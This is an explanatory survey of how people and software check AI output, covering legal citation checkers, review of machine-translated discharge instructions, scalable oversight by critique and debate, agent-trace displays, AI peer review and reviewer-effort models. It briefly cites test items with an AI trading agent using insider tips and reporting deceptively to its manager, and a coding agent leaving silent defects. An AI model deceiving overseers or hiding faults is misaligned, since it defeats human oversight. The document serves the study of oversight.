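GPT-5 with search tools caught the most errors, but about six in ten of its flags were false alarms. It caught 83% of the cases cited for claims they didn't support but only 53% of the wrong page numbers, partly because free databases often omit page numbers. An even larger share of flags would be false alarms in practice, because errors are rarer in real filings than in the test, where the researchers deliberately altered about a quarter of the citations. Current models may do better than GPT-5, which dates from August 2025.

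The test included 132 correct citations that CourtListener's lookup couldn't find. GPT-5 wrongly flagged a quarter of them, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged two-thirds. A person without a lawyer relying on such a checker might delete a real case that helped them. Canada has less of this problem because a free national database, CanLII, covers most decisions since 2001. One Canadian tribunal described checking whether a case exists as "a simple search on CanLII".

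Demir tested a narrower version of the third step. Each model read a passage from a court opinion and chose which of several summaries matched the case cited in the passage. In 1,670 of the 5,314 items, Demir had removed the correct summary, so the right answer was "none of these". The six ordinary language models still picked a summary in 38% to 86% of those items. Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of text, picked one in 30%, but it also answered "none" in 26% of the items where a correct summary was available.

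Jev's advantage here comes from a stricter threshold. Its rates give a d′ of about 1.2, while the best ordinary model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, had a d′ of at least 1.7 because it rarely rejected a correct summary. When Demir accepted an ordinary model's answer only if a probability model agreed, there were half as many wrong citations as with an ordinary model alone. The other answers went to a person for review.

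### Whether sanctions have changed behaviour

Sanctions didn't stop lawyers from filing false citations written by AI. Lawyers knew about Mata from mid-2023, yet the number of US cases involving lawyers multiplied in 2025 and rose again in 2026. By February 2025 one federal court had written that "lesser sanctions have been insufficient to deter the conduct". But AI use grew over the same period and courts got better at spotting false citations, so there might have been many more cases without sanctions.

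The apparent fall in the number of cases may exist only because Charlotin often finds cases late. Robert gives totals of 462, 435 and 376 for the first three quarters of 2026, with 117 so far in the fourth. Subtracting the 2026 cases from the November total leaves about 944 from earlier years, but the database held only about 712 when 2025 ended, so roughly a quarter of the earlier cases were added later. If the third-quarter total grows in the same way, its 14% drop from the second quarter could disappear.

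Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI. Liu and colleagues found no steady improvement in free ChatGPT models, but their test ended with GPT-5.1, before the decline began. Sanctions may have helped too, and the totals don't show how much each cause contributed.

The kind of error may also be changing. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit observed that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or misstatements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). Lawyers who fear a fine may have learned to check that a case exists without reading it. But AI tools that search real databases would produce the same pattern even if lawyers' habits hadn't changed.

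Researchers could test the effect of Florida's rule by drawing random filings from before and after May 2026, looking up every citation, and comparing the change with that in a state without such a rule. They would need to search a commercial database for any cases they couldn't find at first, and read a sample of the real ones. This would count the errors that courts missed as well as those they caught, while a list of sanctioned lawyers covers only errors that were caught.

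## Translations for patients who do not read English

When a doctor gives a patient machine-translated instructions, neither can compare them with the original, because the doctor can't read the translation and the patient can't read the English. Anyone with a legal database can check whether a court case exists, but the doctor has no similar reference, because nobody has published a correct translation of a note written that afternoon.

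About 25 million people in the United States speak English less than "very well". In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) asked 65 physicians about their habits before having them test two tools for checking translations. When writing discharge instructions, which tell patients what to do after they leave hospital, 17% used Google Translate about once a month and another 14% used it more often.

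### How a mistranslation gets past both people

In one instruction, Seattle Children's Hospital told parents to check that their child's nasogastric tube was in the right place before each feeding. The tube carries liquid food through the nose into the stomach, and if it slips into the airway, the food can reach the lungs. One translation of the instruction called the tube a "test tube".

The doctor can't find the error by rereading the English, which is correct, or by reading the translation, which is in a language the doctor doesn't know. The parent sees a grammatical sentence that mentions a test tube. A parent who remembers a nurse demonstrating the check may guess what the sentence means, but another may not know which test tube the hospital means and skip the step.

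A second instruction told patients who felt unwell to take their rescue and controller medicines to avoid getting worse. The translation kept "I do not feel good" but left out the medicines. This error is even harder for the patient to notice because the remaining sentence is accurate and makes sense.

Both examples come from *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025). The study's scorers put them in the worst category, errors that harm the patient. The scorers didn't know which translations were by AI and which were by humans, and the list of examples doesn't separate AI errors from human ones.

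Patients have little reason to doubt a translation that reads well. In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (2025), Xiao and colleagues studied how 452 visitors to a public museum relied on imperfect machine translations. Visitors who didn't know both languages often relied on the translations too much because they had no way to evaluate them and no alternative. Seeing the consequences of an error could make people more cautious. Learning this way is riskier for patients, who may discover an error only after taking the wrong dose.

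### The US rule on machine translation

US law deals with the problem by requiring a reviewer who can read both texts. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health reform law, bars discrimination in health care, including discrimination against people with limited English. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) wrote the detailed regulations, and 45 CFR 92.201(c)(3) covers machine translation. According to eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, a qualified human translator must review a machine translation if any of these conditions applies:

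- the text is critical to the patient's rights, benefits or meaningful access to care
- accuracy is essential
- the original contains complex, non-literal or technical language

The instruction about the feeding tube meets at least the second condition. The rule covers almost every US hospital, clinic and health insurer (Youdelman and de Kervor, 2025, *What is Required Under Title VI and Section 1557*). It is also more specific than the EU's oversight duties, because it requires the reviewer to be a qualified translator. The translator must have shown that they can write and understand both languages and translate accurately, without omissions or additions, so a bilingual nurse doesn't qualify just by claiming to be fluent.

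HHS considered requiring review of every machine translation but decided against it, according to Sheppard Mullin's *AI In Healthcare Translation And Interpretive Services* (2026). A clinic could presumably translate a parking notice without a reviewer. But the law firm notes that many healthcare documents meet at least one of the three conditions for requiring review.

The HHS Office for Civil Rights' letter to healthcare organisations, *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557* (2024), describes an exception for emergencies. An ambulance worker with no other way to communicate may use machine translation immediately, but a qualified translator must check it as soon as practicable. Where no review is required, the office advises warning patients that the translation may contain errors, which leaves the checking to them. California similarly requires a disclaimer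 on AI-written patient communications that no human has reviewed.

### Whether the rule still applies

The rule took effect in July 2024 and was still in the federal regulations on 20 July 2026. Three later developments could make it seem that the rule no longer applies.

In October 2025, a federal court struck down gender identity provisions in the same regulations. HHS announced in June 2026 that it would continue to enforce the protections against discrimination based on national origin, which include the language duties.

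An executive order also made English the official language. The order and the Justice Department memo that followed bind federal agencies, not hospitals, as the National Health Law Program's *Language Access is Mission Critical… and Still the Law* explains.

The third change came on 23 July 2026, when HHS ended liability for unintentional discrimination under Title VI, an older civil rights law. This weakens the department's earlier language guidance, which rests on Title VI regulations. A hospital that skips a translation review rarely intends to discriminate, so a patient would now struggle to bring a complaint under that law. But LeadingAge, an association of aged care providers, notes that the change applies only to Title VI. The machine translation rule is part of the Section 1557 regulations and requires review whatever the hospital's intentions, so it appears to remain in force in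 late 2026.

It is harder to tell how actively HHS enforces this requirement. In September, the HHS Office for Civil Rights (2026) announced an agreement with a Pennsylvania hospital over its care of a deaf patient in the emergency department. The agreement shows that the office still pursues hospitals over communication with patients, but not that it would act against one for using an unreviewed machine translation.

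### Quality estimation and backtranslation

Doctors who don't have a translator can use software to look for errors in a translation. Quality estimation software predicts how good a translation is without a correct version to compare it with. It learns from translations that people have rated, then scores a new translation based on the original text and the translation itself.

Backtranslation means translating the output back into the original language. A doctor who got back the English words "test tube" would see the mistake immediately. A line about medicines that was missing from the translation would also be missing from the backtranslation.

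Backtranslation can introduce new errors, which make a good translation look bad. It can also hide errors. If the software mistranslated "tube" as the foreign word for "test tube", then translated that word back as "tube", the doctor would see a correct English sentence while the parent had the wrong one.

Mehandru and colleagues compared the two tools on Google Translate's Chinese translations of 28 sentences from real emergency discharge instructions. They chose sentences that were complex or had ambiguous words, so errors were more common than in ordinary use. Three bilingual physicians judged that 13 of the translations failed to convey the meaning and rated how much harm each of the 28 could do.

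None of the 65 participants knew Chinese. They first decided without help whether they would give each translation to a patient. Then 30 of them decided again with a quality estimate, and 35 with a backtranslation. The estimate labeled each translation as consistent with the original, retaining most of its meaning, or preserving only some of it.

The main measure added a doctor's confidence to the score for a correct decision and subtracted it for a wrong one. Quality estimates raised the average from 11.2 to 19.6, while backtranslation left it almost unchanged (7.9 before, 8.6 after). But backtranslation worked much better on the dangerous errors:

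| Subject of the sentence | Risk from the translation | Correct decisions with backtranslation | Correct decisions with quality estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drinking enough fluids | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| Surgeons draining a knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Starting two antibiotics | High | 94% | 53% |
| Restarting epilepsy drugs | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |

The labels largely explain this difference. Both high-risk translations carried the middle label, which said they retained most of the meaning. That may have been fair for the whole sentence, but the lost meaning could be the important part. Quality estimation scores general quality and doesn't account for a wrong word in a line about antibiotics being worse than a clumsy phrase in a greeting. The life-threatening translation had the lowest label, yet one in five doctors who saw that warning would still have given the translation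 to a patient.

If doctors had trusted only translations with the top label, they would still have let through 4 of the 13 inadequate ones and held back 5 of the 15 good ones.

Doctors who used backtranslation did worse than the other group on good translations, probably because translating them back into English made some of them look wrong. Backtranslation also didn't help with a lower-risk sentence about avoiding aspirin and ibuprofen, on which only 31% decided correctly.

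On this evidence, a hospital that cares most about preventing serious harm should prefer backtranslation, even though doctors will withhold some good translations. The test used 2023 tools and one language pair, so the percentages may not hold for current software or other languages.

### Comparing meaning instead of accepting a verdict

Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, tested four kinds of help on 73 English speakers who knew little or no Spanish. Each person read 20 English sentences about COVID-19 with Spanish translations and decided whether each was safe to share with a Spanish-speaking neighbour or needed a bilingual reviewer. Half of the translations were safe. After deciding without help, participants saw one of these and decided again:

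- error highlights, in which a program coloured the Spanish words it considered wrong
- a written explanation, in which a language model assessed the translation in a few sentences of English
- a backtranslation
- a question-and-answer table

To make the table, a language model wrote questions about the English sentence and answered each one twice, once from the original and once from the backtranslation. Matching answers appeared in orange and differing ones in blue. For the feeding instruction, a question might be "What must be in the right place before each feeding?", with "the nasogastric tube" in one column and "the test tube" in the other.

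All figures below are shares of the decisions people made after seeing the help. Guessing would get 50% right.

| Help | Correct decisions | Changed from right to wrong | Wrong and not corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | 64.7% | 10.0% | 25.6% |
| Written explanation | 69.3% | 13.3% | 18.1% |
| Backtranslation | 71.6% | 7.2% | 21.1% |
| Question-and-answer table | 76.5% | 7.8% | 15.3% |

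Every method except highlights significantly improved people's decisions. Tables did significantly better than highlights and explanations, but their lead over backtranslation could be due to chance.

Highlights and explanations give the reader an assessment of the translation. Someone who can't read Spanish can only accept or reject that assessment, so it becomes another AI output they cannot check. Highlights are especially hard to use because they mark words the reader doesn't understand. Explanations are easy to read, but they led more people to abandon a correct decision than any other kind of help did.

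Backtranslations and tables let an English speaker compare two pieces of English and judge whether a difference matters. Doctors can do this better than most people because they know which details of an instruction keep the patient safe. The tables also break the comparison into small questions, so the reader is less likely to miss a changed fact in a sentence that otherwise looks the same.

This explanation fits the results, but the experiment doesn't prove it. The four kinds of help came from different programs, and some of the verdicts may have been wrong more often. Users' opinions wouldn't have confirmed it either, because they rated written explanations as helpful as backtranslations and tables (4.39 out of 5 for all three) despite making worse decisions with the written explanations.

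The tables also have the same weaknesses as backtranslation, because half of the answers come from it. The questions are about the original, so they can show that the translation left something out but may not show that it added something.

Even with the tables, people got nearly one decision in four wrong. They were generally better at recognising good translations than bad ones, so their accuracy on bad translations was probably lower than their overall accuracy. Researchers had planted the errors, and Google Translate's own mistakes may be harder to spot.

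These tools give the doctor a partial check but don't help the patient directly. Ki and colleagues point out that a backtranslation into English is useless to someone who reads only Spanish, so the patient still depends on the doctor to use the tools.

### What mandatory review prevents

Martos and colleagues had 34 discharge instructions issued by Seattle Children's translated into four languages, both by professionals and by Microsoft's Azure AI Translator. The table shows how many instructions contained at least one error that the scorers expected to delay care or have a worse effect.

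| Language | AI translation | Professional translation |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 24% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 82% | 38% |
| Simplified Chinese | 88% | 59% |
| Somali | 97% | 32% |

If review brought the AI translations up to the professional standard, it would remove all serious errors from about 65 of every 100 Somali instructions, 44 Vietnamese ones and 29 Chinese ones. For Spanish, the number would be at most 12, and the difference between AI and professional translations was not statistically significant. When the researchers counted shorter sections instead of whole instructions, 7% of the AI's Spanish sections had serious errors, as did 7% of the professionals'.

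However, these professionals translated from the English instead of correcting AI drafts, which is the task the rule requires. A reviewer may miss errors in a fluent draft, as doctors did in AI-drafted messages to patients. The rule sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. More than half of the professionals' Chinese translations contained a serious error, so using a qualified human does not guarantee an accurate translation.

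Reviewers may have less to correct in translations from newer systems. *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues, 2026) found that the language model Claude Sonnet translated 100 instructions accurately into Spanish. In *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT-4 made no potentially harmful errors in Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese or Vietnamese, while Copilot and Google Translate both made some. But that test covered four short instructions in each language, and finding no such errors in 12 translations is compatible with a true rate of up to about 22%.

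Less common languages remain the main worry because there is less translated text to train on. The hospital in Seattle couldn't train its Somali model further because the vendor didn't offer the option.

### What mandatory review costs

Martos and colleagues report that hospitals can get a professional translation within 90 to 120 minutes in exceptional cases, but usually wait several days. A patient going home from an emergency department needs to know that night which tablets to take. HHS's exception for emergencies might cover some of these patients, but HHS's example is an ambulance worker, and it's unclear whether an ordinary late-night discharge would qualify.

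Many patients therefore get nothing they can read. Wu, Mackey and colleagues cite a study in which only 8% of patients who preferred another language received discharge instructions in it. A hospital that gives these patients only English instructions may be breaking the same regulations, which require reasonable steps to give them access. But it avoids the risk of giving out a wrong translation, which would attract more notice than a missing one.

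For a Spanish speaker, an unreviewed translation tonight is probably better than a reviewed one next week. For a Somali speaker, the Seattle results suggest the opposite. A patient who can't read an English sheet knows it and can ask for help, but may follow a fluent mistranslation. The US rule treats all languages alike, so it delays Spanish translations that may need little correction as much as Somali ones that need a lot. Exempting language pairs that a hospital has tested would reduce the delay, but the hospital would have to retest them whenever the software changed.

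A phone interpreter can explain the instructions before the patient leaves. *Evaluating LingualAI* puts the cost of a ten-minute conversation through a phone or video interpreter at $6.90 to $10.60, which is far more than the few cents a translation app costs to run but little compared with the cost of another emergency department visit. But Mehandru and colleagues cite research showing that interpreted conversations don't do enough to help patients remember what to do at home, so patients still need something in writing.

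Hospitals can prepare much of that writing in advance. Of the 34 Seattle instructions, 27 consisted entirely of standard templates. A qualified translator could review each template once in every common language, and staff could then hand it out immediately. Only the sentences a doctor writes for a particular patient would need a new translation. Until a translator could review those, the doctor could use backtranslation to look for dangerous errors and rewrite any sentence that came back wrong.

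## AI assistants that help people check AI output

A backtranslation gives a doctor two English texts to compare, but the doctor still has to notice the difference. An AI assistant can do more of the checking by pointing out a possible flaw in an answer, finding the passage in a document that supports or contradicts the answer, or arguing for the opposite answer. A person then decides. Researchers call this scalable oversight because they want human supervision to keep working as AI outputs become too long or too difficult for people to judge alone. The accuracy warnings that doctors saw in the second Qazi trial are a simple form of it.

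Unlike software that checks formal mathematical proofs, an AI assistant can easily be wrong, so the person has to judge its comments as well as the original answer. The assistant helps only if its comments are easier to judge than the answer. Someone with no time to read a 50-page contract can open page 12 and see whether it contains the clause the assistant quoted. A general remark that the contract looks risky would be much less useful.

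### Critique and debate

Dario Amodei and colleagues described the problem of scalable oversight in 2016. Two years later, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and challenge each other's arguments, and a less knowledgeable judge decides between them. OpenAI researchers then tried critique, in which a model lists the flaws in a text. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues found in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) that critiques of summaries helped people notice flaws they would otherwise have missed, including some that human writers had inserted to mislead readers. Other experiments in 2022 tested whether non-experts could come close to an expert's judgement on difficult questions with a model's help.

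A participant can do well in that last kind of test by answering the questions they know and accepting the model's answers to the rest, but they then catch no errors on the questions where they need help. Critique has a different weakness. AI critics sometimes report problems that don't exist, as *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) mentions in its survey of the field.

Judges are more accurate after a debate than after hearing from a single AI adviser that researchers make argue for the wrong answer half the time, according to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026). Many of the human judges' errors with the single adviser arose because it obscured relevant evidence that an opponent could have pointed out. Most people who use AI, though, see only one model's answer.

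*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports an October 2026 experiment on ten scientific and technological discoveries, in which debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Weaker AI models that judged the same debates had mixed results, and some became less accurate. Debate may also work less well as AI improves. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites tests of four oversight games, in which success rates fell as the supervised system grew stronger.

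### A flat average that hides missed errors

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists as an open question whether people tend to ignore AI assistance or follow it slavishly. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) has since reported evidence on this from 35,613 judgements by 416 people.

The 3,957 questions resembled the work of checking AI systems, and each had a known answer. Some asked whether statements about a country's culture were true. Others asked whether a chatbot's last message was deceptive, or whether a household robot should refuse a task because it was unsafe. People answered alone or with one of two assistants:

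- Claude Sonnet 4.6 offered up to three possible answers in random order, with a short argument for each but no sign of which one it ranked highest.
- Gemini 3 Flash split the question into smaller ones, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the person.

Three people answered each question in each condition, and their most common answer counted. That answer was right 62.5% of the time when people worked alone, 61.7% with Sonnet and 64.5% with Gemini. These overall scores are similar because the assistants had large effects in opposite directions on questions the model itself got right and questions it got wrong. The table shows this for Sonnet, per 1,000 questions, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

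| | Questions | People right alone | People right with the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet right | 653 | 498 | 546 |
| Sonnet wrong | 347 | 127 | 71 |
| All | 1,000 | 625 | 617 |

With the assistant, people got 48 more questions right where Sonnet was right and 56 fewer where it was wrong. Their accuracy on the questions Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. That accuracy is close to a catch rate, although the people working alone weren't reviewing an AI answer. With Gemini, accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8% where the model was wrong and rose by 11.5 percentage points where it was right.

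As with AI-supported mammography, the overall effect depends on how often the AI is right. At the rates in this study, Sonnet's help would raise overall accuracy only if the model were right on more than about 69% of questions, but it was right on 65%. For Gemini, the threshold is about 56%, and it was right on 63%. With a model that was right 95% of the time, help like Sonnet's would raise people's accuracy by about six percentage points, but they would still correct only a fifth of the model's errors.

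This matters because people are useful as a check only when they disagree with a wrong answer. Without help, the people and Sonnet were about equally accurate but made different mistakes, so someone who always knew which of them to trust would have been right on 78% of questions. Shi and colleagues tried 260 set-ups for choosing between them automatically, mostly by comparing how confident the person and the model were. On average, the best rule for each set-up did 0.3 points worse than always using whichever source was more accurate overall.

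The assistants' arguments may have led people away from correct answers. In one example, an AI trading agent bought shares after insider tips and told its manager that it had considered reports of a possible merger. The dataset labels this message as not deceptive because it disclosed the tip, and all three people working alone agreed. Sonnet's list included an argument that the message "attempts to obscure the true basis for the trade", and all three people who saw the list called the message deceptive. They were less confident than the people working alone.

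A list of alternatives didn't protect people from the model's mistakes either. On the deception questions, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong but the right answer was also on the list, only 11% of people who chose from the list chose correctly. Guessing would have been right about half the time, since these were yes-or-no questions. People couldn't see the ranking, so the argument for the wrong answer was probably more persuasive. Gemini was supposed to leave the uncertain parts to people, but on the cultural questions it filled in 96% of the smaller answers itself.

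The results varied a lot by task. Both assistants raised accuracy on questions about bias by more than 30 points, but Sonnet lowered it by 26 points on a set of factual questions, perhaps because it could not search the web. Both also made people worse at recognising unsafe robot plans. Accuracy fell from 89.7% when people worked alone to 81.2% with Sonnet and 84.9% with Gemini.

The study's records don't show that it assigned people to conditions at random, so differences between the groups could explain part of the results. The participants were also online workers rather than specialists. But an earlier study with a related design, *Toward Human AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, supports the same conclusion. On questions where the AI had low confidence, seeing its top two answers raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, mainly because they adopted correct suggestions rather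 than because they overrode wrong ones.

### Linking each finding to the document

An assistant for court staff in Los Angeles had better results. If a defendant never responds to a lawsuit, the court can issue a default judgment, which lets the other side win without a trial. In debt collection cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, only 6% of defendants respond, so there is rarely an opposing lawyer to look for mistakes. The court's attorneys must verify more than a dozen requirements and spend about four minutes on each case.

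*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment. In 4% of them, the court should have denied the judgment because of a major defect, such as a debt that was too old to sue over. In another 10%, it should have reduced the amount. The errors were in filings from companies that buy old debts, not in AI answers, but reviewers of either must find a few errors in plausible documents.

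The team's Default Assistant checks each requirement in several steps. The software retrieves the most relevant pages of the case file, and a language model picks out the quotes and tables it needs. The software then looks for each quote in the original file, replaces the model's version with the exact text and discards any quote it can't find. The model then writes a recommendation based on the remaining quotes. The reviewer sees "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", a short explanation and the quotes, each with a link to its page in the file.

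In a randomised trial, 66 law students reviewed 12 cases each, with or without the assistant. Average accuracy on the requirements rose from 88% to 94%, a relative gain of 6.0%, and the students spent 25.9% less time on each requirement. The results by type of defect show that this wasn't just a change of threshold:

| Defect in the filing | Reviews with the defect | Caught alone | Caught with assistant | False alarms alone | False alarms with assistant |
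|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court should reject the request | 11 | 73% | 82% | 18% | 9% |
| Court should reduce the amount | 18 | 61% | 94% | 7% | 9% |
| Company should amend the filing | 44 | 86% | 89% | 31% | 18% |

The catch rate rose for all three types of defect, while false alarms became rarer for two and barely changed for the third. But the number of defects is small, so the increase from 73% to 82% is one extra case.

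The links make a recommendation quick to verify. A case file averages about 55 pages, and someone checking the date of the last payment may have to search many of them. With the assistant, the reviewer can open page 2 of the complaint, for example, and read the sentence that gives the date. Students' errors fell by 47% for that date, 62% for the amount owed and 48% for the debtor's address, all of which otherwise require a search through several documents. Matching each quote to the file also stops the model from inventing quotations, which has been a problem for lawyers who use AI.

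A genuine quote can mislead if another page contradicts it, and a link can't point to a missing document. Students using the assistant caught most of its wrong recommendations, but for several requirements they got slightly fewer of those cases right than students working alone. The loss that Shi and colleagues measured therefore occurred here too, but it was much smaller than the gain from correct recommendations.

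The assistant was also right on about 93% of requirements, far more often than the models in Shi's study, so it would have raised the students' average even if they had accepted every recommendation. No group saw the recommendations without the quotes, so the trial can't show how much of the gain came from the links. Students with the assistant did slightly better than the assistant alone, which suggests that they used the quotes to correct it, but the difference could be due to chance.

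The benefit for the court could be larger or smaller than for the students. The students had a checklist and up to ten minutes per case, and even without AI they rejected more defective cases than the court had. The court had rejected none of the 92 requests in the audit sample, although six had defects serious enough to justify rejection. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study with the court, which could also show whether reviewers stop opening the links once they get used to the assistant.

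### Checking the work of AI agents

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as visiting several websites and combining what it finds. Any step could contain an error, so a person has much more to check than with a single answer. Agents usually display a record of their actions to help people check them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies of how well people find errors in these records, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser.

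In the first study, participants used the agent's existing display, a long list of steps with screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it, and only three people noticed.

The second study compared shorter summaries. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a checklist of the answer's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the summaries, so the comparison is rough. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable, but an agent can have a sensible plan to look up the price of a child's ticket and still fail to find it.

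For the third study, the researchers built a new display around the checklist and linked each item to highlighted text and screenshots. Each participant judged four answers with each display, and half of the answers were wrong. The counts below are calculated from the published averages.

| | Existing display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
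| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new display helped people find errors faster but didn't help them find more. The small rise in accuracy came entirely from two fewer false alarms. People who missed an error were also more confident with the new display, which makes them less likely to look again or ask someone else. With only 12 participants, a modest improvement in accuracy is still possible.

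The checklist may have caused some of the false confidence. It showed a green tick wherever the agent had recorded meeting a requirement, even if it hadn't met it. The Default Assistant's quotes, by contrast, come directly from the case file, so they give reviewers independent evidence. The new display linked to the websites the agent had used, but a row of ticks gives people little reason to open them. Participants often checked the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere.

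The same problem occurs in programming. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people worked with a coding agent that sometimes produced silent defects, faults that cause no visible failure. Participants who missed these defects were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks that couldn't have exposed the fault, and others saw evidence of the fault but misinterpreted it. An assistant could help the first group by suggesting a test that would fail if the code were wrong, but people would still have to understand the result.

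### Letting AI do the checking

If people follow an assistant's mistakes so readily, it matters how many errors AI finds by itself. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers and had AI systems review the papers. Some errors altered a statement, and others deleted one, such as a sentence about how the researchers had calculated their main measure. The final errors were fairly subtle because an early version of the test was too easy.

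The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 of the 100 errors, and the worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. All the systems together caught 93, which shows that they catch different errors but also share some weaknesses. If the eleven runs in Litvak's results had missed errors independently, together they would have caught practically all 100.

All seven errors that no system caught were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, along with the details of the plan they had registered in advance. Without this information, readers can't rule out that the researchers tried several analyses and published the one that worked. A checklist of what every paper must contain would catch omissions better than another AI reviewer.

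Litvak didn't measure false alarms, and they may be numerous. GPT-5.5 found 71 errors but made 512 comments, or about 51 per paper. Some of the other 441 comments may have pointed to real flaws in the original papers, but nobody checked. The eleven runs together produced more than 3,600 comments, including duplicates. To find all 93 errors, an editor would have to read about 360 comments per paper for about nine errors in each.

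In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms that human and AI reviewers made of 82 papers from Nature and its sister journals. GPT-5.2 got 60.0% on a combined score for being correct, important and well supported, compared with 48.2% for each paper's best human reviewer. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewer, but their correct ones were more often important. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms raised issues that no human reviewer had mentioned.

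However, the AI reviewers repeated one another more than the human reviewers did. Kim and colleagues compared pairs of reviewers and found that the issues raised overlapped by 21% for two AI models and 3% for two humans. An AI would therefore add more new findings to a human panel than to a panel of other AIs. The scientists also noted that the models often didn't know a research field's conventions and lost track of details in long supplementary files. An editor without that specialist knowledge would find it hard to spot those mistakes in a review.

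### When a reviewer checks anything at all

Even a reviewer who could find an error may decide that looking for it isn't worth the time. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, gives a mathematical model of this decision. It assumes that a draft contains a serious error with probability q and that someone who keeps looking finds the error after κ minutes on average. After V minutes of checking, the chance that the draft still contains an undiscovered error is

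q · e^(−V/κ)

Suppose a missed error costs c minutes later on, while fixing one now takes R minutes. Another minute of checking is worthwhile as long as the remaining chance of an error, divided by κ and multiplied by the saving of c − R minutes, comes to more than one minute. The reviewer should therefore stop once the remaining chance falls to

q† = κ / (c − R)

In Lijo's example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, fixing it takes ten, and missing it wastes ten hours, so q† is about 0.85%. If the AI gets 10% of drafts wrong, the reviewer should check each one for about 12 minutes. If it gets 1% wrong, less than a minute is enough. In both cases, 0.85% of drafts are still wrong afterwards. The catch rate drops from about 92% to 15%, even though the reviewer is behaving sensibly. Under this model, a better AI saves time but doesn't lower the residual error rate until its own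 error rate is below q†.

Making errors easier to find lowers the residual error rate. If links to the source halved the average search time to two and a half minutes, the rate would also halve, to about 0.42%. This is a reason to prefer an assistant that points to evidence over one that is slightly more accurate but gives only a verdict.

The calculation depends on how often the AI is wrong, which reviewers usually have to guess. Lijo tested what happens when the guess is too low by having Claude Sonnet 5.5 review short financial briefs, each with nine figures from company filings. The model could look up one line of a filing at a time. It was told to count each lookup as 3 minutes and a missed error as 10 hours lost. Looking up all nine lines would therefore take 27 minutes, which is worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contain an error.

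When Lijo gave the checker the true error rate, it nearly always looked up everything or nothing. It skipped all lookups in three out of four briefs at an error rate of 2%, and checked every line at 10% and above. Partial checks would have had some value, since even a single lookup caught about a third of the planted errors.

Lijo then planted errors in 30% of 40 briefs. The checker caught all 12 errors when its instructions included the true error rate. When the instructions gave the rate as 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of the briefs and missed nine of the 12 errors, so 22.5% of the briefs were still wrong. Adding an instruction to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of the 40 reviews, the checker noted that the 3% figure was unverified but still looked up nothing.

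The checker corrected the error every time it looked up a line that exposed it, so it failed through lack of effort, not lack of ability. The test covered only one model, with the costs written into its instructions, and doesn't show how people would behave. For automated checking, though, a fairly simple remedy is to have the software require all nine lookups instead of letting the checker decide how many to make. Anyone who wants to skip lookups would first need about 67 fully checked briefs with no errors to show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 4.5%.

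## Mathematical proofs checked by computer

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof and rejects the proof if any step fails. Unlike an AI reviewer, it cannot skip steps to save time. Mathematicians adopted these programs because, as the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains, no researcher can personally verify every result. The proof assistant best known among mathematicians is Lean, which dates from 2013.

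A computer can check a proof only after it has been rewritten as computer code. This used to take experts so long that few proofs were checked this way. AI now does most of the rewriting, and *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can follow.

### A one-line proof

Lean's official manual contains this complete theorem and proof, in the chapter *Validating a Lean Proof*:

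`example : 1 + 1 = 2 := by rfl`

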